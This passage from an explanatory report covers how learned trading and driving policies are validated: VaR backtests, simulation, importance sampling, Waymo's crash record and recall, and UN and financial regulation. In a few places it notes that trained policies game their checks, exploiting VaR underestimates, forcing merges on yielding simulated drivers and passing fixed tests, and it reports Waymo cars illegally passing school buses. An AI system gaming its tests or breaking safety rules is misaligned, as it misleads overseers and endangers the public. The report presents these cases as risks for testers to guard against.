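| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 | 89% | 44% |
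| 5–9 | Yellow | 1.70–1.92 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | Under 0.1% | 3% |

A correct model leaves the green zone by chance about 11% of the time, and a model with twice the permitted breach rate stays in it about 44% of the time. A green result is therefore weak evidence that a model is accurate, although a red result is strong evidence of a fault.

More data would help. With 1,000 days and a threshold of 15 breaches, a firm would wrongly reject a correct model about 8% of the time and miss the 2% model about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days take four years, and by then both the market and a policy that keeps learning may have changed.

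Training a policy under a VaR limit rewards it for finding positions whose risk the VaR model underestimates, because these earn more for the same estimated VaR. A VaR model that passed its backtest on the firm's older portfolios may therefore fail on the policy's, so the firm should repeat the backtest with the positions the policy chooses.

The timing of the VaR estimate also matters. A program that sells everything before the close has an end-of-day VaR of zero, however much it risks during the day. Banks have to compare VaR with both their actual result, which includes trades made during the day, and the result that the previous evening's holdings would have produced. Only the first comparison can show this program's losses, because it holds nothing overnight. That comparison would count every losing day as a breach, so the firm would need a VaR estimate that covers trading during the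 day.

### Breaches that come together

Four breaches in a year put a bank in the green zone even if they happen on four consecutive days. If each loss is 3% of the portfolio, the bank loses more than 11% in less than a week. Breaches tend to cluster like this when a model estimates risk from a long, calm period and reacts too slowly to turbulence.

The economist Peter Christoffersen proposed a standard test for this in 1998. It compares how often breaches occur on days that follow a breach with how often they occur on all other days. In the example, breaches occur on three of the four days that follow a breach, but on only one of the other 245. The two rates should be about equal if the model is correct, so the test decisively rejects this model.

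This version compares only neighbouring days, so it would miss breaches that come every second day. Other tests measure the time between breaches. All of them work poorly with small samples, because a year with two or three breaches contains very little information about their pattern.

### Can anyone backtest expected shortfall?

Expected shortfall (CVaR) depends on the size of the worst losses, so counting breaches is not enough to test it. A simple check compares the average loss on breach days with the model's prediction. If the model predicts an average of 4% and the year has six breach days with an average loss of 5%, the model appears to underestimate these losses. But if five of the losses were 4% and one was 10%, the whole difference comes from one day.

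In 2011 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed that expected shortfall is not "elicitable", meaning that no scoring rule always gives the true value the best average score. Squared error is such a rule for the mean, and VaR has one too. Some people concluded that it was impossible to backtest expected shortfall.

Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely replied in 2014 that a scoring rule is needed to rank competing models but not to test whether one model is correct, and they proposed several such tests. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel then proved that VaR and expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair, so firms can rank models that predict both. The theoretical objection is therefore much weaker, but extreme days are still scarce.

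The Basel Committee avoids the difficulty by using expected shortfall to set capital and VaR for the backtest. Each trading desk must also backtest its VaR, and it loses permission to use its model if it has more than 12 breaches in a year at the 99% level or more than 30 at 97.5%. Both thresholds are nearly five times the number expected from an accurate model. A desk could also have the expected number of breaches and still underestimate their size, as a trading policy that sells crash insurance might.

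### Who decides what the domain requires?

Legislators decide what traffic law requires, and courts fill the gaps. German law says that a car may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed, and courts have set the minimum difference at 10 kilometres an hour for lorries. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they themselves decided to use the one for lorries. They also found that the German zipper-merge rule contradicts the right of way of traffic on the main carriageway. Recorded traffic cannot resolve this contradiction, and they ask legislators to clarify it.

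Engineers have more freedom to choose values with RSS. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* offers values for the company's RSS software but calls them "only suggestions and open for discussion". Arizona's Institute of Automated Mobility (IAM) plans to choose representative values for several safety measures from American driving data, according to its *Naturalistic Driving Behavior*. Mobileye, which invented RSS and sells driving systems, is an IAM member, so it has both expertise and an interest in the result.

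Governments set the standard of a competent and careful driver, though manufacturers may get more say in what it means. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposes that manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the standard, using either a reference driver or a behaviour-based approach. This would avoid forcing every company to use a flawed model, but regulators would have to judge each company's explanation, and two companies could meet the same legal standard with different levels of caution.

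Inverse constrained learning infers the constraint from recordings of past drivers, so whoever selects the recordings decides whose driving it is based on. Engineers can leave out drivers who broke a written rule. Where no rule exists, such as for how much room to leave beside parked cars, they have to judge for themselves whether the drivers were careful.

In trading, regulators set the confidence level and the consequences of too many breaches, while a firm's risk committee usually decides how much money a program may risk. A backtest can confirm that losses exceed $1 million on about one day in a hundred. Whether the firm can afford those days depends on its capital and on how far the losses exceed $1 million, so the committee has to consider both when it sets the limit.

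## How is a driving policy tested before and after release?

Once engineers trust a safety rule, they still have to test whether the trained car follows it. Simulation can cover millions of situations, but only those its programmers thought to include. Driving on public roads also exposes the car to situations they missed, but serious crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes a long time. Developers therefore start with simulated scenarios and move on to closed tracks, supervised driving and finally driverless service.

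### Scenario tests

A scenario test puts the policy in one defined situation and checks whether it breaks a rule. For a cut-in, engineers might vary the gap, the speeds of both cars, how sharply the other car moves across, and the grip of the road. With 20 values for each of these five quantities, there are 3.2 million versions. Because the test is repeatable, engineers can change the policy and rerun the failed versions to see whether the fault is gone.

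The share of scenario versions that a policy passes doesn't measure how often it will crash, because some versions are much more common on the road than others. Suppose one policy passes 99.9% of them, and its 3,200 failures all involve gaps under four metres on an icy road. Another passes 99.99%, but its 320 failures are ordinary cut-ins on dry asphalt. The second policy will probably crash more often despite its higher score. Scores also rise if developers train the policy on the scenarios it failed and then retest it on the same ones, so they need to keep some scenarios out of training.

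The list of test scenarios always has gaps. In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an odd angle, and the software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. Even thousands of tow-truck scenarios would not have revealed this error unless one included a vehicle being towed that way.

### Replayed traffic and closed-loop simulation

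Recorded traffic is a cheap source of realistic scenarios. Replaying it is a good way to test a car's perception but a poor way to test its driving, because the recorded road users cannot react to what the car does.

Suppose the recorded car drove at 15 metres per second with another car 20 metres behind it. The tested policy slows to 12 metres per second for a cyclist. The car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the tested car after about seven seconds, although a real driver would have slowed down. The Munich motorway study excluded such collisions from its results for this reason.

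Replay can also hide a dangerous action. If the recorded driver signalled for several seconds and another driver made room, a policy that swerves into the same space without signalling passes the test, because the gap opens whatever the policy does. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues found in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) that accuracy in predicting a recorded driver's path is a poor guide to how well a planner drives in a simulation that reacts to it.

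In closed-loop simulation, the result depends on how the other road users react. Suppose the tested car travels at 10 metres per second and merges 10 metres ahead of a car doing 15. If the simulated driver brakes at 4 m/s² after half a second, the gap shrinks to 4.4 metres and the merge looks safe. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the cars collide. A policy trained among drivers who react quickly and yield can learn to force its way in, and it will pass a test that uses the same simulated drivers. Engineers should therefore test a policy with simulated drivers that were not used in training, including distracted ones who react slowly.

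### Checking the simulator

The simulator also needs testing, which engineers can do by driving a manoeuvre on a track and comparing it with the same manoeuvre in simulation. Small differences matter most when the car barely avoids a crash. For example, a simulated car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 50 kilometres an hour stops 40 centimetres short of an obstacle 12.5 metres away. If the real car manages only 7 m/s², it hits the obstacle at 15 kilometres an hour.

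Simulated drivers are harder to check than simulated brakes. Their average speeds and following distances may closely match recordings even if none of them ever runs a red light, because such drivers hardly affect an average. Comparing the rates of hard braking, near misses and traffic violations is a better test. Matching rates still do not prove that simulated crashes are realistic, since there are few recorded crashes to compare them with.

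According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to understand the limits of their simulation tools and show that the results are credible. Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. This approach seems more useful than certifying a simulator once, because a tool that models dry motorways well may be useless for modelling pedestrians in snow.

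### Searching for rare failures

Most simulated trips contain nothing dangerous, so engineers make dangerous events more common and correct for this afterwards. The method is called importance sampling. If p is the probability of a trip in real traffic and q its probability in the altered simulation, then:

crash rate = average over simulated trips of (crash × p/q)

Here "crash" is 1 if the trip ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose a sudden cut-in happens on one real trip in 10,000, and the policy crashes in 2% of them. Its true rate is two crashes per million trips. If the simulator produces a cut-in on half of all trips, 10,000 trips will include about 5,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 1/10,000 divided by 1/2, or 1/5,000. The weights add up to 100/5,000, or 0.02, and dividing by 10,000 trips gives the true rate of two per million. Ordinary simulation would need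 50 million trips to produce 100 crashes.

The correction depends on knowing how common cut-ins are in real traffic. If they actually happen on one trip in 2,000, the true crash rate is five times the estimate. The method can also miss failures unrelated to cut-ins. A crash on a trip without a cut-in has a weight of about 2, which is 10,000 times the weight of a crash on a trip with one, so a single such crash would raise the estimate from 2 per million to about 200. If the policy has such failures but none occurs in the 10,000 trips, the estimate looks precise but is far too low.

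In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to decide when simulated drivers should do something dangerous. They removed uneventful moments from the training data so that the learning program learned mainly from those that affect whether a crash happens. This made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than simulating ordinary traffic. The program controlled the surrounding traffic, and the tested car did not have to use reinforcement learning. The researchers also drove a real car on test tracks while a computer added virtual vehicles around it.

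The University of Michigan group behind that work has since turned it into a two-part driving test. One part checks basic skills in set scenarios, and the other estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic where rare events happen more often. In a 2025 trial, Autoware Universe passed 6 of 14 basic scenarios and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The group has also released TeraSim, an open-source simulator that searches for dangerous events its users haven't listed.

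Generative models can also create scenes that no car has recorded. In February 2026, Waymo described a simulator, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that produces artificial camera and laser-sensor data for events such as a tornado. These scenes can reveal a failure, but they are little help in estimating how often cars will crash, because nobody knows the value of p for an invented scene.

### Track tests and supervised driving

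A track test uses real brakes, tyres and sensors, with a foam dummy in place of a child running into the road. It can reveal faults that the simulator leaves out, such as a camera dazzled by low sun. But each run takes minutes, and a few successful runs don't show that failures are rare. If a car stops for the dummy 20 times out of 20, its true failure rate could still be almost 14% at 95% confidence. Track tests are therefore better for checking the simulator and demonstrating particular skills than for estimating how often a car fails.

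On public roads, a supervisor takes over when the car seems about to make a mistake. Engineers then simulate what would have happened without the takeover. Suppose supervisors take over once every 10,000 miles, and the simulations predict that one in 50 of those cases would have ended in a collision. The estimated collision rate without a supervisor is then one per 500,000 miles. If one in ten would actually have ended in a collision, the car would crash five times as often as estimated.

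Takeover counts are hard to compare between companies. A nervous supervisor takes over more often, and a company can reduce its count by testing on easier roads. A falling count may also mean that supervisors have stopped paying attention, as the operator had in Tempe.

### How many miles without a death?

In driverless service, no supervisor can step in to prevent a crash, so the crash record reflects the car's own mistakes. Most people care mainly about deaths, which are rare. If a fleet's true death rate is λ per mile and deaths occur independently, the probability of no deaths in n miles is e^(−λn). Setting this equal to 5% gives λn ≈ 3.0, so if a fleet has no deaths in n miles, the 95% upper confidence bound on its death rate is about 3/n per mile.

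In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation compared such bounds with an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet needs 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death, to show that its rate is no higher. Each death raises the requirement:

| Deaths so far | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million |
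|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 711 million |

A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, and its chance of having none would be only 22%. Proving a smaller improvement takes far more driving. A fleet whose true death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers would have to drive about 13 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that it is safer, which would take 50 years at five million miles a week.

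Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the distance required by the calculation for a fleet with no deaths. That calculation does not apply to Waymo because people have died in crashes involving its cars, even though the Waymo is not always at fault. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, which did nothing to cause the crash, and one man was killed.

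The national rate is also a poor comparison for a city taxi, since it includes motorways and country roads. It divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, so a death in a two-car collision is spread over the miles of both cars. A company that counts every death in a crash involving one of its cars, but only its own miles, would look worse than the national average even if its cars drove like everyone else's.

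### Waymo's crash record

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It includes them in a category for crashes that seriously injure or kill anyone, inside or outside its car. The company publishes how many fewer crashes its cars had than the human benchmark and the percentage reduction, from which the approximate counts follow:

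| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

The benchmark starts from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the areas where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, which avoids the problem with two-car collisions.

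Waymo then adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive within each city. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in the centre and two in the suburbs. If 20% of human driving is in the centre, the city average is 2.8. If 70% of the taxis' driving is in the centre, the adjusted benchmark is 4.8. A fleet with a rate of 3 would look slightly worse than the average driver without the adjustment, and 38% better with it. The adjustment is reasonable, and crash rates vary widely by location. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

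Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals for its crash rates with an exact method based on the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The method finds the lowest and highest true rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed number of crashes. For three crashes, the range is 0.6 to 8.8. If the benchmark of 58 expected crashes is exact, this means a reduction of 85% to 99%. Waymo's method for the percentages also allows for chance in the benchmark, but this adds little uncertainty because human drivers have covered billions of miles.

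These intervals account for chance but not for errors in the data. The count of three includes only cases in which a police report confirms a serious injury or death, and Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If five unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 86%.

Waymo raises its human benchmark for crashes that cause any injury because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, its estimated reduction in these crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments are not corrected for underreporting, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

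The improvement differs by type of crash. The fleet had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 expected from the benchmark. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, and these now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. The figures include collisions in which another driver hit the Waymo from behind, because the company counts crashes regardless of fault.

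### Objections to the comparison

The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that Waymo's cars are better than a careful person. Waymo replies that it aims to measure its effect on current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The reply is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection. Even if half of the 58 expected serious crashes involved impaired drivers and were left out, with no change to the miles, Waymo's three would still be about 90% fewer than the remaining 29.

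Waymo's cars are also newer than average. To address this, the company cites a study it did with the reinsurer Swiss Re on insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's fleet had 92% fewer injury claims than vehicles overall, and 90% fewer than vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore seems to explain very little of the difference.

Robotaxis sometimes drive with nobody inside, which must account for some of the fall in injuries because there are fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by a similar amount, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. This is good evidence that crashes in general fell too.

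The record leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. Police data also omit untouched vehicles, so counting them only for Waymo would make the comparison unfair. But this means that if a robotaxi stops suddenly and makes a cyclist swerve into a van, the cyclist's injury is not counted against the robotaxi.

The most important limit when testing a new policy is that the 271.3 million miles combine many versions of the software. Over five million miles, a new release that was no safer than an average human driver would be expected to have about one serious crash, so it would have roughly a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo says that its crash statistics are not meant to show that the system is safe enough, and that it decides this separately before each release.

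These figures measure the whole service, including the vehicle's sensors, maps and onboard checks and the remote staff who assist it. Waymo uses reinforcement learning in training but has published no comparison of crash rates with and without it. The figures are good evidence that the service is safer than average human driving on these streets, but they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

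### A traffic rule that failed after release

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around the front of a stopped bus while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October covering about 2,000 vehicles. The agency said similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

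In November, the school district in Austin, Texas, told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. The district said at least five of these incidents happened after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. In one, a child was still in the road. In December, Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA for 3,067 vehicles and reported that they had all received corrected software by November 17. The district recorded more violations after that date, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

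The law is clear, and a designer could write it as G(bus_stopped ∧ stop_arm_out ⇒ ¬pass). This specification is sound, but the policy broke it, and the first correction did not fix the failure. In its account, NHTSA does not attribute the fault to reinforcement learning.

Waymo's crash statistics could not have revealed this failure, because the table above does not count a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, however close it came to a child. A school district found the pattern using footage from bus cameras. To find such failures before others do, a company has to check its road recordings against each traffic rule, using a program that can recognise a bus's stop arm. If that program relies on the same perception software that missed the arm on the road, it may miss the violation too.

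### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

On June 24, 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, approved Regulation No. 185 on automated driving and a parallel global technical regulation, No. 26. Both apply to systems that do all of the driving within stated conditions, whether or not they use reinforcement learning. The new rules set no formula for driving in general comparable to the cut-in formula in Regulation 157, which covers only lane keeping on motorways.

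The two texts have different legal effects. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, such as EU members and Japan, which recognise one another's approvals. The global technical regulation also covers the United States, China and Canada. It has no direct force, and NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each country must complete its own rulemaking before any part of it applies there.

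Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force at the end of that period, around January 30, 2027, though individual countries can choose not to apply it on that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier expected date, about a month after the vote.

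The required level of safety is at least that of a competent and careful human driver. This is stricter than Waymo's benchmark, the average of all drivers. Waymo's closer comparison is a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the conflict, but the company applies it to particular situations and has no crash rate for it. Under the proposed guidance on the new rules, manufacturers choose how to apply the careful-driver standard and explain their choice. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objects that a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria. The objection is strong because the two reference drivers in Regulation 157 brake at different times even in a simple cut-in.

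The manufacturer has to make its argument in a safety case, which states claims about the system, the reasons to believe them and the supporting evidence. For a robotaxi, one claim might be that it always stops for school buses. The evidence could include simulations in which the bus's stop arm is hidden from view, track tests with a real bus, and a review of every school bus the fleet has encountered. After the first violation in service, the company would have to revise the claim or fix the car. The authority reviews the safety case and may run its own tests.

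The rules also require a safety management system, the company's procedures for finding risks, approving changes and acting on incidents. An auditor might ask who can block a software release and what happened the last time someone tried. Evidence about the vehicle must come from virtual tests, track tests and real traffic. According to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules depend more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This suits a learned policy, which developers could otherwise train to pass a fixed test, but it gives whoever judges the safety case a lot of influence. In University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the engineer Siddartha Khastgir calls this approach a departure from traditional vehicle regulation.

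After release, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and record safety data. As Consumer Reports describes the draft, they must notify authorities promptly of critical events, report significant events soon afterwards, and send periodic reports on wider trends. Consumer Reports wants American reports to include the miles driven, because a count of crashes means little without the mileage, and to state whether remote staff were involved. NHTSA already requires reports of certain crashes, and Waymo's figures come from these reports. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) proposed to continue this reporting for three years with reduced requirements.

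Monitoring can also use warning signs that appear before any crash. A European Commission study, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), tested several on American recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. A score of 0.883 means that the measure ranks a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. That is useful for spotting trends across a fleet, but an alarm for single events would mostly flag normal driving because there is so much more of it.

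### What regulators still have to settle

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly intervenes after sale. Consumer Reports warns that a safety case without independent review could become a paperwork exercise, and asks for outside experts or NHTSA to check it. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance, which will include safety cases. China's national standard, by contrast, is binding and applies to new vehicle types from July 1, 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

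UN Regulation 185 needs correcting. A British paper from September 2026 found that some of its requirements have no matching assessment and some of its assessments have no matching requirement. A manufacturer could therefore have a duty that authorities have no instructions to check.

Japan has asked for a review of end-to-end systems, which drive with a single network. It is concerned that it is hard to see why such a system acted as it did, reproduce the behaviour or find the cause of an accident. These problems also make test results less informative, because engineers who don't know why a car passed can't be sure which changes to the road would make it fail.

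The Netherlands proposes to regulate AI through the manufacturer's procedures for data, training and testing, so that each model update would not need a new approval. Separate approvals would be slow and could delay a correction like the one for school buses. But retraining can make a policy worse at something it used to do well, and the authority would depend on the manufacturer's tests to detect this.

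## How is a trading policy tested before and after release?

Developers can test a trading policy on decades of recorded prices before it places a real order. They usually start with this backtest, then use data kept out of training, a simulated market, stress tests, a technical test with the exchange, small live trades and a gradual release. Backtesting a VaR model is different because it only compares predicted losses with actual ones. A trading team can run thousands of backtests in a week, while a driving team may wait years for enough crashes to measure safety. But if the trading team keeps only the best result, it may have chosen a policy that did well by chance.

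### Recorded prices do not react

Suppose a share costs about $10, a million shares change hands each day, and the price typically moves by 2% a day. A policy buys at the recorded price of $10.00 and sells the next day at $10.10. In the backtest, an order ten times as large earns ten times the profit, so training pushes the policy towards the largest order the limits allow.

In a real market, large orders move the price. A common rule of thumb, the square-root law, estimates the cost of an order by multiplying the share's daily volatility by the square root of the order's fraction of daily volume. An order for 1% of the volume then costs about 0.2% of the price, and an order for 10% costs about 0.63%. If the policy pays this cost both when it buys and when it sells, the results are very different:

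| Shares bought and sold | Profit in the backtest | Profit with the cost of moving the price |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $600 |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | −$2,700 |
| 400,000 | $40,000 | −$62,000 |

With a fixed strategy, this error only makes the profit estimate too high, but training pushes a learned policy towards the orders with the largest error.

Backtests also make loss limits look easier to keep than they are. When a policy sells shares to stay within a drawdown limit, the backtest fills the whole order at the recorded price. In a real market, a large sale would lower the price and deepen the drawdown.

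### The best of many worthless strategies

Suppose a firm trains 100 policies, using 20 combinations of settings with five random starting points each. None has any skill, so each has the same expected return as cash. The firm tests them all on one year of prices and compares their Sharpe ratios. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above cash divided by the standard deviation of returns, scaled to a year.

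With one year of data, chance alone spreads the measured ratios around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If the results are independent, the best of the 100 will have a ratio of about 2.5 on average. At a volatility of 10%, that means a return 25 percentage points above cash, from a policy that is worthless. More trials raise this figure, and more data lowers it:

| Worthless policies tested | Average best Sharpe ratio, one year of data | Average best Sharpe ratio, four years of data |
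|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 |

The same thing happens with safety limits. Suppose each of 20 policies has only a 10% chance of staying within its drawdown limit in any given year. If their results are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one stays within its limit in the test year. If the firm releases a policy that passed, that policy still has a 90% chance of breaking its limit the following year.

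In 2014, David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a correction called the deflated Sharpe ratio. It first estimates the best ratio that luck would produce among N independent trials:

SR₀ = √V × [0.423 Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))]

Here V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ, and e is about 2.718. The correction then compares the winner's ratio, SR, with this benchmark:

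DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1)/4 × SR²) )

T is the number of returns, s is their skewness and k is their kurtosis. Both ratios are per period, so with daily data an annual ratio has to be divided by √250. The skewness and kurtosis terms lower confidence in a profitable strategy that has rare, large losses, such as one that sells crash insurance.

Suppose the best of the 100 policies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.0 after 250 days, and its returns follow a normal distribution. If it were the only policy tested, its confidence level would be above 0.99. But the luck benchmark for 100 trials is 2.5, and measured against that benchmark, the confidence level (the deflated Sharpe ratio) falls to 0.68, well below the usual requirement of 0.95. If the policy had kept the same Sharpe ratio over four years, its deflated ratio would be above 0.99.

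The correction works only if the firm counts every trial, including those it abandoned. Policies trained on the same data tend to be similar, so 100 policies may amount to far fewer independent trials, and someone has to estimate how many.

### Data kept out of training

A policy can memorise the prices it trained on, so developers test it on a later period. In a walk-forward test, they might train on 2018 to 2020 and test on 2021, then train on 2019 to 2021 and test on 2022, and so on. Each round trains only on data the firm could have had before the test period began.

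Information about the future can still leak into training. If developers choose the shares from today's stock index, they leave out companies that have since gone bankrupt. If they scale prices by an average over the whole dataset, the policy's inputs in 2018 depend partly on prices from 2022. If they change a setting because of a bad result on the held-out year and test again on the same year, that year has become part of training, and the new test counts as another trial.

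Even a clean test period may contain no crisis. If severe crashes occur independently and on average once every ten years, a three-year test has a 74% chance of missing them all. A policy can then appear to keep within its loss limit only because the test included no conditions likely to cause a breach.

### Simulated markets

Recorded market data doesn't include reactions to the policy's trades, but a simulator can add them in several ways. The simplest simulators replay recorded prices and charge the policy for moving them, for example with the square-root law. More detailed simulators replay every recorded order and match the policy's orders against them, but the recorded traders don't respond to the policy. Agent-based simulators fill the market with programs that respond to the policy's trades. RBC used this kind of simulator to train Aiden.

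Developers often check a simulator by comparing its statistics with those of real markets. Real prices have more extreme moves than a normal distribution predicts, and turbulent days tend to follow one another. A simulator can reproduce both patterns and still mispredict how traders react to a large sale. A firm can test the simulator better by replaying its own past orders and comparing the simulated price changes with the real ones, though it has few orders larger than usual to replay.

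### Stress tests and the exchange's own test

RTS 6, the European regulation that also sets pre-trade limits, requires firms to test an algorithm before release. According to the FCA, firms must make sure that the algorithm behaves as intended, does not contribute to disorderly trading, and works effectively in stressed markets. They must also run a conformance test to check that it works with the systems of the trading venue or of the broker that provides access to it. This test would show, for example, whether the program correctly handles a rejected order, but not whether placing the order was a sound decision.

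Article 10 of the FCA's version requires a yearly test that trading systems and controls can withstand increased order flows or market stress. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explains in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that systems must be able to process twice the firm's highest message volume of the previous six months. If a firm's peak was 40,000 messages a second, it has to test at 80,000.

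A capacity test checks the computers, but a learned policy can fail even at normal volumes if prices move in a way that was absent from its training. A better stress test for the policy would simulate an 8% overnight fall in all shares, the loss of most buyers, or a two-second delay in the price data, and then check that the policy stays within every limit. As with driving scenarios, developers need to keep some of these tests out of training.

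### What the FCA found at ten firms

In a review published in August 2025, the FCA examined ten firms that trade with their own money. It read their latest self-assessments and validation reports, requested data and met with them. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, but their simulation tests varied. Some firms invented stress scenarios, some replayed historical crises, and others did both. The better firms quickly added each new market crisis to their test data.

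At some firms, the simulations were unsophisticated or did not seem to consider a wide range of market scenarios. Some firms ran tests but had no formal written procedures. Firms that used algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulations, and some poorly understood how the suppliers had developed the algorithms.

Good pre-trade controls do not make up for weak simulations, because a policy can drive the price down with thousands of small orders that each pass the controls. The review doesn't report how many firms had each weakness, and it covers algorithmic trading in general without discussing reinforcement learning.

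The firms released algorithms in phases, starting with small pilot trades in the real market, which they examined closely. Many also repeated the full review of an established algorithm before using it in a new market.

Pilot trades are good for finding faults in the connection to the exchange or in how the program counts its holdings, but they are a poor test of whether the policy makes money. After one month, the measured annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 3.5, so a policy with a true ratio of 1 could easily look very bad or very good. A ratio of 1 would be two standard errors above zero only after four years of trading.

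A firm can learn about trading costs much sooner, by raising the order size in steps and comparing the actual price with the simulated one each time. If orders for 1,000 shares cost what the simulator predicted but orders for 10,000 cost three times the prediction, the firm should correct the simulator before it allows larger orders.

### When retraining requires a new test

RTS 6 requires a new test after a "material change" or "substantial update". In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA says it would be good practice to consider retesting after changes such as retraining or modifying a machine-learning component. It also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change.

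Suppose a firm retests only when an update changes the average order size by at least 10%. If weekly retraining raises the average by 5% each time, no single update triggers a test, but orders are 63% larger after ten weeks. The firm could avoid this by comparing each new version with the last fully tested version instead of last week's.

The briefing is not binding. In it, ESMA acknowledges that neither RTS 6 nor the law behind it specifically addresses AI, and recommends using existing duties instead. Firms must validate their algorithms every year, and supervisors should check how firms take AI into account when they do so. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, so ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects an algorithm's decisions. The EU's AI Act does not currently treat AI-based algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, though the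 list of such uses is reviewed every year.

### Guidance for American banks

On April 17, 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 15-year-old guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) divides validation into three parts. For a trading policy, the conceptual soundness review would examine the reward, inputs and assumptions. Outcomes analysis would compare predicted trading costs with actual ones, and ongoing monitoring would check whether the policy still works as markets change. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough authority to get a model changed.

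The guidance on model risk is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, so a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for ignoring it. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

It isn't entirely clear whether the guidance covers a learned trading policy. It excludes generative and "agentic" AI but includes other AI models. Researchers call every reinforcement learning program an agent, but the exclusion is probably meant for newer systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own, often with a language model. The guidance also defines a model as something that produces "quantitative estimates", while a policy produces actions. Many policies choose actions by estimating the reward of each, so a bank would have a weak case for treating them as exempt. The OCC's *Model Risk Management*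 (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced a plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds.

### Nasdaq's learned waiting time

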